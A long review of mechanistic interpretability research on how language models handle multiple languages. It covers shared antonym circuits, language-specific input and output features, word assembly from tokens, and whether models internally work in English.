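The biggest gap in the graphs is at the circuit's main step. They contain features for "small" and "antonym", and features for "large" further along, but they don't show how the antonym features get the model from "small" to "large". This happens in attention, which the method takes as given. Lindsey and colleagues draw the connection as a dotted line and describe it as a kind of counterexample to their approach.

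An attention head selects earlier positions to read from, transforms the information there, and copies the result to the current position. A head that read from "petit" and turned smallness into largeness would supply the missing step. *Antonym heads predict semantic opposites in language models*, a forum post, reports similar heads in models of various sizes and designs. It examines the part of each head that transforms information, and finds heads that map "hot" to "cold", "true" to "false" and "north" to "south".

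Four months after the first study, Kamath and colleagues returned to the French prompt with a method for explaining where heads look. A head gives every earlier position a score, and it looks more at positions with higher scores. The score depends on the state at the current position and the state at the earlier one. If sparse autoencoders split the first state into features with strengths f and directions d, and the second into features with strengths g and directions e, the score is approximately

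score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ W eⱼ)

where W is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. The full version also has terms for constants and for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that contribute most to the head's choice of where to look. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much of each link in the graph passes through each head.

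Kamath and colleagues found that a limited set of heads carries the links from small to large. "Opposite" features at the current position and "adjective" features at the earlier position help direct these heads. When they suppressed the "opposite" features, the probability of "grand" fell considerably, and the model began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

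This fills much of the gap for French. The explanation is still incomplete because a head divides its attention among positions, and the method doesn't directly explain why one position gets more than another. Kamath and colleagues also analyzed only the French version. The model could use different heads for each language, with the same operand features going in and the same "large" features coming out, and the earlier interventions would have given the same results. There is therefore better evidence that the three languages share this step's inputs and outputs than that they share the step itself.

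Their result also weakens the synonym experiment a little, because in French, removing the "opposite" features was enough to produce words close in meaning to "small". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the antonym features and added synonym features at the same time, so the suppression alone may have produced some of their synonyms. The operand swap doesn't have this problem, since removing smallness gives the model no reason to say "froid". It also needed a much weaker intervention. For both reasons, it is probably the best evidence of the three.

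### What the hand-made groups leave out

Lindsey and colleagues call the antonym, smallness and "say large" groups multilingual. Together, the groups contain 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on the prompts in all three languages, but only 10 (37%) mattered enough in every language to remain in all three pruned graphs.

Pruning may exaggerate the difference. A feature just above the cutoff in French and just below it in Chinese counts as missing from the Chinese graph, even if its effect is nearly the same in both. But the model may also represent the same meaning with a somewhat different mix of features in each language. The count of 20 out of 27 covers only features that had already been placed in the multilingual groups and excludes the language track, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole circuit is shared.

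The grouping also affects what the interventions can show. Changing a whole group shows that the group works across languages, but one or two of its features might produce most of the effect. Lindsey and colleagues call their simplified diagrams subjective, and someone else might divide the same graph differently. A single box labelled "antonym" looks the same whether the three languages use identical features or merely similar ones, so the feature counts are a useful check on the diagram.

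They found similar structures on three other sets of translated prompts, about the colour of aubergines, the capital of Peru and the chemical symbol for gold. In each set, features active in all three languages made up 0.8–2.6% of the graph's nodes, while 10–58% of the paths to the answer ran through them. These features have a lot of influence for their number, but in some graphs most paths bypass them and may run through language-specific parts instead.

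This evidence comes from a few short prompts with one-word answers, in languages with plenty of training text. Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as proof that such mechanisms exist, and warn that the selection is biased towards cases where their tools worked. The results support the conclusion that Haiku can solve a simple antonym task using parts shared across English, French and Chinese. The study does not estimate how often the model works this way, or establish whether it does so for, for example, a long argument in Swahili.

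### Antonyms in other models

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the antonym study on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They used a larger set of 54 prompts, which asked for the opposites of six words ("big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold") in nine languages. They traced circuits through the model's own neurons instead of training a transcoder. This avoids a transcoder's errors but still treats attention as fixed.

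Arora and colleagues then measured how well each neuron in these circuits separates, for example, the Chinese prompts from the rest. Their measure, the AUROC, is the chance that the neuron has a higher value on a randomly chosen Chinese prompt than on a randomly chosen other prompt. An AUROC of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish them, and 1 or 0 means it separates them perfectly. They looked more closely at neurons with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

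Hundreds of neurons strongly tracked the language, and tens tracked either the word's meaning across languages or the scale it belongs to, such as temperature for "hot" and "cold". Meaning neurons were in the early and middle layers, and scale neurons were only in the middle. Language neurons occurred throughout, with a large peak in the final layers. The description of one early-layer neuron mentions both a German and a Spanish word for "cold". Llama's overall arrangement is close to Haiku's, where a shared group for predicting a size word may play a similar part to Llama's scale neurons.

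With only six prompts per language, some neurons will reach a high score by chance. One neuron separates the Hindi prompts perfectly but is described as responding to names with endings like "-berg".

Arora and colleagues found no single neuron for the antonym relation itself, although in a task about state capitals they had found an important neuron that was active on every prompt. The lack of an antonym neuron needn't conflict with the antonym features in Haiku, because a transcoder feature can combine the activity of many neurons. Llama could also handle more of the relation in its attention heads. Still, the replication did not locate the shared operation, which is the part of the circuit that would most clearly count as one computation.

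*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which mostly covers Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports a later Anthropic experiment with the Chinese prompt in a newer model. The experiment used a "Jacobian lens", which finds a direction for each word in the vocabulary that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. On the Chinese prompt, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from "大" to "长", the Chinese for "long", so the output again stayed in Chinese. This intervention replaced the result of the antonym step, whereas the Haiku experiments replaced its input or the operation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* calls the lens an imperfect approximation, so it may miss other representations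 of the same answer.

In the Sonnet study, researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" in passages written in Spanish. When asked which language the passage was in, the model said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The representation the model uses to answer questions about a language thus seems to be separate from whatever keeps its writing in that language. The early features in Haiku evidently belong to the second kind, since replacing them changed the language of the answer.

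### The same experiment with a picture

Yang and colleagues have built attribution graphs for prompts that contain images, so the experiment could be repeated with a photograph in place of the word "small". Their method also holds attention fixed and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from each graph, so the same gaps would remain.

The most important test would again be swapping the operand. Suppose the model sees a photograph of something tiny, is asked for the opposite of what the picture illustrates, and answers "large". Researchers would replace the smallness features activated by the picture with heat features from an English text prompt. The answer should change to "cold". They would then try the reverse, inserting smallness features from the photograph into a text prompt about something hot. The answer should change from "cold" to "large".

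This experiment is harder to set up with a photograph than with a translation. "Petit" has a fairly definite meaning, but a photograph of an ant shows something small, dark and alive. A few solved examples before the question could establish which property matters. The question must not mention size, and the picture must contain no writing, or the text could supply the operand. The smallness may also be spread over many image tokens, whereas researchers can make the change at a single position for "petit".

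Where the heat features work would matter as much as whether they work. If they work when inserted at the image tokens, the picture feeds into the circuit that the languages share. If they work only at later text tokens, the model may first be turning the picture into something like a caption and then solving a text problem. The computation would still be shared, but the image would join it much later than a French word does.

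Swapping the operation would be less informative about images, because the request for an opposite would still be in words. A change from "large" to "tiny" would show that the shared operation can act on content from a picture, but not that a picture can specify the operation. An image version of the output-language swap would require a model that also produces images. Researchers would replace the features that lead to a written answer with those that lead to a picture, and the model should then draw something large.

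Researchers should report the strength of the intervention for each of these tests, along with the effect of random features at the same strength. The heat features worked on the French word at 1.5 times their normal activity. If they changed the answer for a photograph only at ten times their normal activity, and random features at that strength disrupted it nearly as often, there would be little reason to think the model normally uses the circuit for pictures.

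## How language-specific input and output stages work

In the antonym experiments, Claude 3.5 Haiku represented the language separately from the meaning. Those experiments showed little about how a model converts the words of one language into shared features, or converts those features back into words. The most detailed study of these two stages uses much smaller models, which the researchers trained for the purpose.

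For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained 12-layer models with about 178 million parameters on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of a model's training text, and the other four languages split the rest equally. They also trained 4-layer models on simple stories in the same five languages. All the models use the same tokenizer, built from equal amounts of text in each language, and the transcoders were also trained on the languages in equal proportions.

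### Scoring features by language

Harrasse and colleagues give each feature a multilingual score, which measures how evenly its activity is spread over the five languages. They take short snippets of text and count a feature as active in a snippet if it fires on at least one token. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a feature's active snippets that come from each language, then

score = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₅ ln p₅) / ln 5

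The numerator is the entropy of the distribution, and dividing it by ln 5 keeps the result between 0 and 1. A feature that fires only on French scores 0. One that splits its activity evenly between two languages scores ln 2 / ln 5 = 0.43, and one that fires equally often in all five languages scores 1.

A feature can score fairly high even if it fires mostly on one language. If 60% of its snippets are English and 10% come from each of four other languages, it scores 0.76. The score also doesn't depend on why a feature fires, so a feature for commas would score close to 1 without representing any shared meaning.

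The researchers average the scores in each layer, giving more weight to features that fire often. In the 12-layer models, the average is low in the first layers, peaks around layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0) and falls again towards the output. The profile is similar at all four proportions of English. It also appears in another 12-layer model, trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English. A shared middle stage therefore doesn't depend on English or on having a dominant language.

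Harrasse and colleagues go further and call the shared middle stage a fundamental architectural property. The 4-layer models are evidence against such a strong claim, because all their layers have similar scores. The researchers think this means a model needs a minimum size to develop the three stages. That's plausible, but the 4-layer models also learned from simpler text, so depth may not be the only reason.

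The low scores in the first layers also depend partly on how the score is calculated. Harrasse and colleagues calculated it in two ways, once from a large sample of text and once from the 100 snippets that activate each feature most strongly. Both versions rise and then fall across the layers, but they differ most in the earliest layers, where the top-100 version is lower. In layer 0, most features respond mainly to a single token, so their top 100 snippets come from the languages that use that token. A layer has only about 25,000 features for a vocabulary of nearly 120,000 tokens, so many of these features also respond to unrelated tokens, which raises their score in the large sample.

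The researchers chose to report the top-100 version. In the first layers, it mostly identifies features for particular words, which count as language-specific because most words belong to one language. This is a weaker claim than saying the model has a separate input stage for French.

### A different profile in Llama

Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found nearly the opposite in the early layers. They studied Llama 3.2 1B, a small 16-layer model, using text in 15 languages. Of about two million features, they identified 540 as specific to one language and another 503 as shared by several. The language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers, as were those shared by 2 to 8 languages. Features shared by 9 to 15 languages were in the early and middle layers.

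The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two studies count different features. Andrylie and colleagues kept a feature only if, in at least one language, it fired on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. Hardly any single word makes up 10% of a text, so this rule removes nearly all the features for individual words, which give the early layers their low scores in Harrasse and colleagues' study. The features that remain in those layers probably respond to things that many languages have in common, such as punctuation. The choice of model can't explain the disagreement, because Harrasse and colleagues also traced Llama 3.2 1B and again found higher scores in the middle layers. Scores jumped in the last layer, which they think may come from how their transcoder was trained.

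A third study fits this explanation. In *LangFIR*, Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026) looked for features in Llama 3.1 8B that fire in every sample sentence of a language. A feature had to fire only once per sentence to pass this test, which is easier than firing on a tenth of all tokens. Nearly all the features that passed also fired on every sequence of random tokens, so they couldn't be specific to the language. After these were removed, fewer than five features per language remained in a late layer. The remaining features were most numerous in the model's earliest and latest layers.

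| Study | Which features count | Where single-language features are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Harrasse and colleagues | All, weighted by how often they fire | Early and late layers |
| Wong and colleagues | Those that fire in every sentence of a language, but not in every random sequence | Earliest and latest layers |
| Andrylie and colleagues | Those that fire on over 10% of tokens and in 98% of examples in some language | Middle and late layers |

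Part of the difference may come from the type of dictionary used. Andrylie and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on the MLP output of each layer. If several layers in a row strengthen the signal for Thai, each autoencoder may contain its own Thai feature. A cross-layer transcoder may need only one feature for all those layers, so it would have fewer late features.

All three studies find language-specific features in the late layers, so the evidence for a language-specific output stage is stronger than the evidence for a language-specific input stage. Some of the features classed as language-specific represent subjects that come up mostly in one language, rather than the language itself. Among the features that Andrylie and colleagues assigned to Korean, some respond to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, and one of the Hindi features responds to the word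 for Pakistan.

### Putting words back together

If the first layers mostly contain features for words and fragments of words, they may mainly serve to join the fragments into words. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) examined how Llama 2 7B handles words like "unhappiness", which can be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". They took the model's state at the last fragment and inserted it into a new prompt, in place of a word that the model had to repeat. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole original word in 64% of cases, so the state at that one position had come to represent the entire word. For 23% of words, this didn't work with any layer.

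Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which components assemble tokens into words. They took English words that normally form one token, cut them in two, and compared the model's late state with the state for the intact word. The match was much closer for some cuts than for others. Llama 2 7B treats "ad" + "vanced" almost exactly like "advanced", but after "advance" + "d" it predicts endings such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" started a new word.

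One experiment used pairs of words that share a fragment to separate the roles of attention and the MLP. "Po" + "or" gives a good representation of "poor", while "err" + "or" gives a poor one of "error". The last fragment is the same, so the difference must come from what attention brings from the first. Copying the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) from "poor" to "error" moved the final state 53% of the way towards "poor". In pairs with the same first fragment, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the same layer's MLP output also moved the final state 53% of the way. So attention carries information about the earlier fragment forward, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

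Longer words take more layers to merge. Llama 2 7B had done most of the merging by layer 2 for words split into two pieces, and by layer 6 for words split into six. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) shows that models merge the pieces step by step. A Qwen3 model receives the name "Layla" as "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" can be read from the model's state in the first layer, and the full name in the fifth. The paper reports such merges in several languages, including Gujarati.

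Some languages need much more assembly than others. With Qwen3's tokenizer, Hindi needs more than four times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Odia, another Indian language, about ten times as many. The tokenizer that Harrasse and colleagues built is much more even, averaging 1.97 tokens per Arabic word and 1.53 per English word, but it splits Arabic words into less meaningful pieces. English "reading" becomes "read" and "ing", which both have a meaning. The Arabic for "the radar", *al-radar*, becomes "al-r", "ad" and "ar", so even the article "al-" isn't a separate piece. By their count, 89% of the Arabic fragments have no meaning of their own, compared with 58% of the English ones.

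In Harrasse and colleagues' attribution graphs, features in layers 0 to 3, the first third of a 12-layer model, assemble Arabic words before features for the meaning appear. This roughly matches Busigin and Pinter's finding that assembly takes up the first 6–30% of the layers in twelve models, though they tested only English words. Assembly takes longest in models that learn a separate vector for each position in the text, as Harrasse and colleagues' models do. Busigin and Pinter suspect that such models first have to identify which token comes just before which, but they haven't tested this.

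Arabic still reaches the shared features in layers 5 and 6. Words that the tokenizer leaves in one piece can reach them much sooner, and in some graphs, features in layer 0 already link words with the same meaning in different languages. The length of the input stage therefore depends on both the word and the language.

### Choosing the language of the output

Near the output, the model has to turn shared features for a meaning into a word in the right language. Harrasse and colleagues attribute this to a small group of features in late layers that are active almost all the time. They call a feature specific to a language if it fires on at least 3% of all tokens and at least half of the snippets it fires on are in that language. A few of these features fire on 50–100% of the tokens in their language. The tokens on which they don't fire are mostly at the start of a snippet, where the text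 could still be English, French or German.

(This definition is hard to reconcile with the 77–84% overlap with English features mentioned earlier. A feature could belong to two languages only if exactly half of its snippets came from each, so the overlap should be close to zero. The reported figures must measure something else, and they are poor evidence about how training data affects sharing.)

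In the graphs, the late language features receive input from early features and from the tokens. It makes sense that a model would detect the language from its input and pass this information to the last layers. Harrasse and colleagues say that the late features read the language "linearly" from the early ones, but their method holds attention and the other nonlinear steps fixed, so every link in the graph is linear by construction. The graphs are therefore better evidence of where the signal comes from than of how the model processes it.

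To test the late features, the researchers set the features for one language to zero and added those for another, at the strengths they had on a translated prompt. The right word in the new language then rose a long way in the model's ranking, showing that the late features affect the output language. But getting that word to first place usually required changing other features too or searching for the right strength.

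Other researchers have had more success by intervening earlier. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) increased the activity of a single feature in one layer of Gemma 2 by the average difference between its activity on English sentences and on their translations. In the best cases, this switched the output from English to the target language 90% of the time. It worked best in the middle-to-late layers.

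*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) offers an explanation for why the last layers aren't the best place to steer a model. For each layer, the researchers calculated one direction per language, the average activity on that language minus the average on the others. They then measured how much of the pattern of correlations between these directions comes from a single common component. The larger that share, the harder it is to tell the languages apart in that layer. Steering worked best in layers where shared structure and language-specific signals were in balance, which in the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B include layer 23. The intervention is too unspecific in layers where shared structure dominates, and the model often can't recover the quality of the text in layers where language-specific signals dominate.

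This may be why the swap in the small models fell short. A change in the last layers leaves the model little chance to adapt its word choice to the new language. Qian and Scherrer's signal for English output in Gemma 3 4B was also about halfway through the layers.

Switching the language also tends to make the text worse. When Andrylie and colleagues amplified all the features for one language at once, Llama 3.2 1B wrote in that language more often, but more of its text was incoherent. In one example, the model was writing a Python program and switched only the text inside the quotation marks to German, which contained a basic grammatical error.

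Wong and colleagues tested steering against naming the target language in the prompt. On translation from English, naming the language worked better, with an average score of 30.8 against 21.8 for steering (the score multiplies the share of outputs in the right language by a measure of translation quality). When the models had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language, steering scored higher on a measure of answer accuracy, 19.4 against 10.8, because the prompted models nearly always replied in English. Steering the language features can therefore sometimes overcome a model's tendency to reply in English after a long English text.

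English is an exception in several of these studies. Removing the Portuguese or German features made Llama 3.1 8B worse at predicting text in that language and had little effect on other languages, but removing the English features did almost nothing. Harrasse and colleagues also found fewer frequent features for the dominant language than for the others. They suggest that English is the default output, as it seems to be in Haiku, and needs less of a signal. Wong and colleagues think information about English may be mixed with general concepts and spread over many features, so that their method misses most of it. These experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

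### Why models still do worse in other languages

A model can use the same middle layers for all languages and still be better at some than others. Even the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained on equal shares of the five languages did better in English. The researchers attribute this mainly to the input and output stages. In their account, fragmented words send a weaker signal into the shared features, and the late features that turn the result into Arabic or German words are too weak.

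To study the late features, the researchers fine-tuned the model, training it further on Arabic, Chinese or German alone. They then continued training the transcoder on the new model and compared each feature's direction before and after. The late layers changed most, and the features that changed most in the last layer now raised the probability of words in the target language more than before. The researchers conclude that these were the features that had needed repair.

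This doesn't quite follow. Training only on Arabic rewards a model for making Arabic words more likely everywhere, so its late Arabic features would probably grow stronger whether or not they had caused its earlier mistakes.

Individual prompts provide more direct evidence, and some of it points to the middle layers. The model trained on 90% English data failed when asked for the opposite of "men" in Arabic. Its graph lacked a group of features for men and women that was present when the model answered correctly in other languages, so a competing circuit that copies "men" from the prompt determined the answer. Adding the missing features and suppressing the copying ones produced the right word. The models trained on 50% English or less had the group in Arabic too. In this case the problem came before the output stage, because the Arabic prompt never properly activated the shared part of the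 circuit.

The repair is weak evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers tried strengths of up to 30 in both directions until one worked, and strongly activating features for women would probably make a model say "women" in many situations.

For the input stage, researchers measured how strongly a prompt's tokens activate the features needed for the answer. The activation was weaker in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into more pieces, with a correlation of −0.82. But the study covered only five languages, and Arabic differs from English in many ways besides how the tokenizer splits its words.

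Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, give a reason to doubt that splitting words in the wrong places is the main problem. They studied why models do worse on languages like Turkish, which build long words out of many parts, than on languages like English. They found no evidence that it matters whether the tokenizer splits words at meaningful boundaries, but some evidence that the general quality of the tokenization does. The gap shrank most when the languages had equal amounts of training data, adjusted for the extra bytes that some languages and scripts need to express the same content.

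That correction could matter for Arabic as well. Harrasse and colleagues set each language's share of the training data in tokens. Arabic takes 1.97 tokens per word and English takes 1.53, so the same number of tokens covers about 22% fewer words in Arabic. A single Arabic word often includes what English writes as separate words, such as "the" or "and", so the shortfall in content is probably smaller. Since all the models used the same tokenizer, the study can't separate the effect of badly split words from that of having less Arabic to learn from.

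## Whether the shared middle is neutral or English

A middle stage that all languages share could still be an English one. Like the antonym experiments, most of the evidence for sharing fits a model that translates into English and back about as well as it fits a language-neutral format. Researchers have defended three positions:

- The model works in English. It chooses the important words of a French text in English, then translates them.
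- The model works in concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to other words.
- The model works in neutral concepts, and English is only the language it writes in by default.

The difference matters because a model that worked in English might lose distinctions that English doesn't make, and carry English speakers' assumptions into its answers in other languages.

### A detour through English words

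The dispute began with Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by a fifth French word such as "fleur" (flower). They applied the logit lens at the last token of the prompt to track the probabilities of the correct "花" and its English equivalent "flower" through the layers. They used 139 Chinese words that, like their English equivalents, are single tokens, so they could compare the probabilities directly.

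In the first half of the layers, neither the English word nor the Chinese one had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The same happened when the models had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence. When they only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English one.

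Wendler and colleagues nevertheless rejected the conclusion that Llama 2 translates into English. They calculated how close a state h is to the vocabulary as a whole, which they call token energy:

E² = (average of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t) / (average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s, t)

Here uₜ is the vector that the unembedding step uses for token t, and cos² is 1 for two vectors along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. A typical token's own vector would have an E of about 1. In the 80-layer model, E stayed around 20% until layer 70, including the layers where English was ahead, and then rose to about 30% as Chinese overtook it. So most of the state seems to hold information unrelated to the next word. Wendler and colleagues concluded that the model's internal common language is "not English but concepts", and that these are biased towards English.

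Token energy (E) gives limited support for this. It reaches only 30% even in the last layers, when the model is about to write a Chinese word, so a low value can't rule out that a state stands for a particular word, in English or any other language.

### Why a neutral concept can look English

The logit lens scores each word by multiplying the state by that word's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. As an invented example, suppose a state consists only of the concept of a flower, at strength 20, and that the vector for "flower" extends 0.5 in the concept's direction while the vector for "花" extends 0.3. The scores are 20 × 0.5 = 10 and 20 × 0.3 = 6, so the lens makes "flower" e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "花". The lens can therefore strongly favor an English word even when the state contains no trace of any language.

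Training would tend to produce such a difference. If nine tenths of the text is English, the concept of a flower usually comes before an English word, so training strengthens that link most. The vocabulary adds to the effect, because even a neutral state has to lie nearest to some token, and most whole-word tokens come from the most common language. Only 13% of the Russian words that Wendler and colleagues used were single tokens, compared with 43% of the German and 55% of the French ones. The first fragment of a Russian word may begin many unrelated words, so it is a poor match for any one concept. The researchers suspect that differences in tokenization explain why the detour through English was less pronounced for Chinese in the repetition task.

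Other ways of reading the same states give different results. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compares the logit lens with two alternatives on exam questions in ten non-English languages. The first, the tuned lens, adjusts each layer's state before decoding it. The second skips decoding and finds the language whose typical states are most similar to the current one. The logit lens gave English the most weight, while the other two methods favored the language of the question. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

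Neither alternative is neutral, though. Researchers train the tuned lens to predict the model's final state, which is already in the output language, so it may hide a real intermediate step in English. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for that reason. The comparison with typical states uses text in each language, so it may pick up traces of the input language that have little to do with how the model handles the content. Bayazit and colleagues point out that none of the three methods can be checked against a known correct answer.

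The nearest words also change with the training data. Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, report that a model trained on balanced data activates related languages during translation instead of a single pivot. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) describes a Japanese-trained model whose states decode mostly to Japanese from the early layers, even on an English question. A shared middle evidently doesn't require English, since *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* finds that one also forms when the training data contain no English. These results don't settle whether models trained mostly on English work in English.

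### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that they do. They studied free writing in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin rather than single-word answers. Each of four models wrote 720 sentences, and the researchers checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens readings. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote a French sentence about a boat, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared before "eau", "lac" and "soleil".

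| Model | Words whose English equivalent appeared |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55% |
| Aya-23 35B | 50% |

Some of these matches are uninformative because the word is spelled the same in both languages, like "water" in Dutch. Nouns and verbs often had an English equivalent in the readings, but in Llama and Aya, small grammatical words such as "du" and "le" rarely did. This is evidence against the model forming a complete English draft internally, and Schut and colleagues limit their claim to words that carry meaning.

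Since these percentages come from the logit lens, they can't distinguish English words from neutral concepts that lie near them. The steering experiment is more informative. To make a model write about love, for example, researchers subtract its state for "hate" from its state for "love" and add a multiple of the difference while it writes:

h ← h + γ (h_love − h_hate)

The number γ sets the strength. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for 72 words in five languages and counted a sentence as a success if it contained the intended word and remained coherent. Vectors made from English text generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in. The researchers argue that in a universal concept space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

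But vectors from different languages could be estimates of the same neutral direction, some noisier than others. A model that has read far more English probably represents English sentences more cleanly, so the English estimate would be the best one. The vectors for a concept were quite similar across languages, especially in the early middle layers, though each also had a part specific to its language. Averaging the vectors from several languages other than English could separate the two explanations. If the average worked as well as the English vector, noise would explain the English advantage. If the English vector still worked clearly better, the case for an English-shaped space would be stronger.

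Schut and colleagues also mixed the states for the same fact in two languages, such as the capital of Canada in English and in Dutch. Accuracy stayed roughly between its levels in the two languages, and the models tended to answer in English. This fits their view, but we would also expect it if the representation of the fact were language-neutral and the models defaulted to English when the language signals conflicted.

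Other evidence that English has a special role doesn't depend on the logit lens. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that models do better in a language the more closely its middle-layer routing resembles the routing for English. English could be the working language of those layers. Or the layers could contain general-purpose experts that English text uses well because the model has seen so much of it. In that case, any language that used those experts well would have routing similar to English.

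### Averaging a concept over five languages

The best-known causal evidence for neutral concepts comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They gave Llama 2 7B two translation prompts, for example one asking for the German word for "book" in Italian and another asking for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" prompt, one layer at a time. The result depended on the layer:

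| Layer of the copied state | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16–31 | "book" in Italian |

At the last token, the model determines the output language in earlier layers than the concept. In the layers between these two points, researchers could change the language without changing the concept. The model could still have a separate version of each concept for each language, such as a German "book" that it maps onto an Italian one.

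To test that possibility, they collected the states for "book" from prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged them, and inserted the average at the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each state is the sum of a shared concept part and a language part, then

average state = concept part + average of the five language parts

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are inseparable, the average should be a muddle that the model can't translate. The model translated it into Chinese, and the correct word became more probable than with a state from a single language. Averaging over different prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Dumas and colleagues compare the effect to a majority vote, and they found it in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Llama 2 7B could also write definitions from averaged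 states, and these were about as good as the ones it wrote when prompted normally.

The experiment is good evidence that the model doesn't keep separate concepts for each language, at least for simple words, but much weaker evidence that the shared concepts aren't English. If the model turned the German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words into something like the English word "book", averaging the five results would also work and would also reduce noise. Leaving English out of the source languages doesn't rule this out, because the model could still translate the words into English internally.

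A better test would use distinctions that English lacks. German has two verbs for "know", "wissen" for facts and "kennen" for people and places, and French has the equivalents "savoir" and "connaître". Researchers could insert the model's internal state for "kennen" into a prompt that asks for a French translation. A model that represented the verb only as the English "know" would have no basis for choosing between the French verbs, while one that kept the distinction should choose "connaître". Dumas and colleagues note that their study doesn't cover words like "Waldeinsamkeit", a German word for a feeling of solitude in the woods.

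### English as the default output

The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku help explain the preference for English. In the antonym task, Lindsey and colleagues found that the shared features for saying "large" often have stronger direct links to the English words "large" and "big" than to words in other languages, which depend more on language-specific features.

This may be largely the same finding that Wendler and colleagues reported in Llama 2. The direct link from a feature to a word depends on how well the feature's direction matches the word's output vector, and the logit lens measures the same match for the whole hidden state. Saying that the concepts lie closer to English and saying that they connect more strongly to English words can therefore be two descriptions of the same arrangement. Researchers still dispute whether English also shapes the steps before the model chooses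 a word.

The features for English quotation marks are separate evidence about the output language. Lindsey and colleagues found that their direct effect on the features for saying "large" in English is weak and mixed. They work mainly by double inhibition, suppressing features that lower the score of "large" in English and raise it in other languages. The strongest such link goes to a feature that favors words for "large" in Romance languages such as French. Producing English by suppressing the alternatives makes sense if the model would write English anyway. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features, with English as the default output.

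This account rests on graphs for a few short prompts, and the published language swaps don't test it directly because they always add features for another language. A simpler intervention would suppress the French features and add nothing. If English is the default, Haiku should then answer "large". Results from other models suggest that English is the default. In BLOOM, concept neurons found in Spanish text came to produce English text from an empty prompt, and removing the English features from Llama 3.1 8B hardly affected its English.

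The signal for English output that Qian and Scherrer found in Gemma 3 4B also seems to be separate from the content. They chose sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the state at the prompt's last token from the successful run into the failing one. At layers 15 and 16 of 34, a state from a successful translation into English switched the output to English equally well whether it came from the same sentence or an unrelated one. From layer 17 onwards, the state from the same sentence worked better, so it must also have carried content. On reading-comprehension questions, copying the state from a correct run gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while states from other questions left accuracy near chance. The language signal also appeared before the content in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less clearly in Llama.

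Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, but the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so the signal could just reflect that request. Their stronger argument is that switches to other languages mostly appeared later, around layers 22–24. Those switches were often rare, though, with at most 12% of outputs changing between close relatives such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk. An early language signal also isn't unique to English, since Dumas and colleagues, using single words, could switch Llama 2's output to Italian before the concept was encoded.

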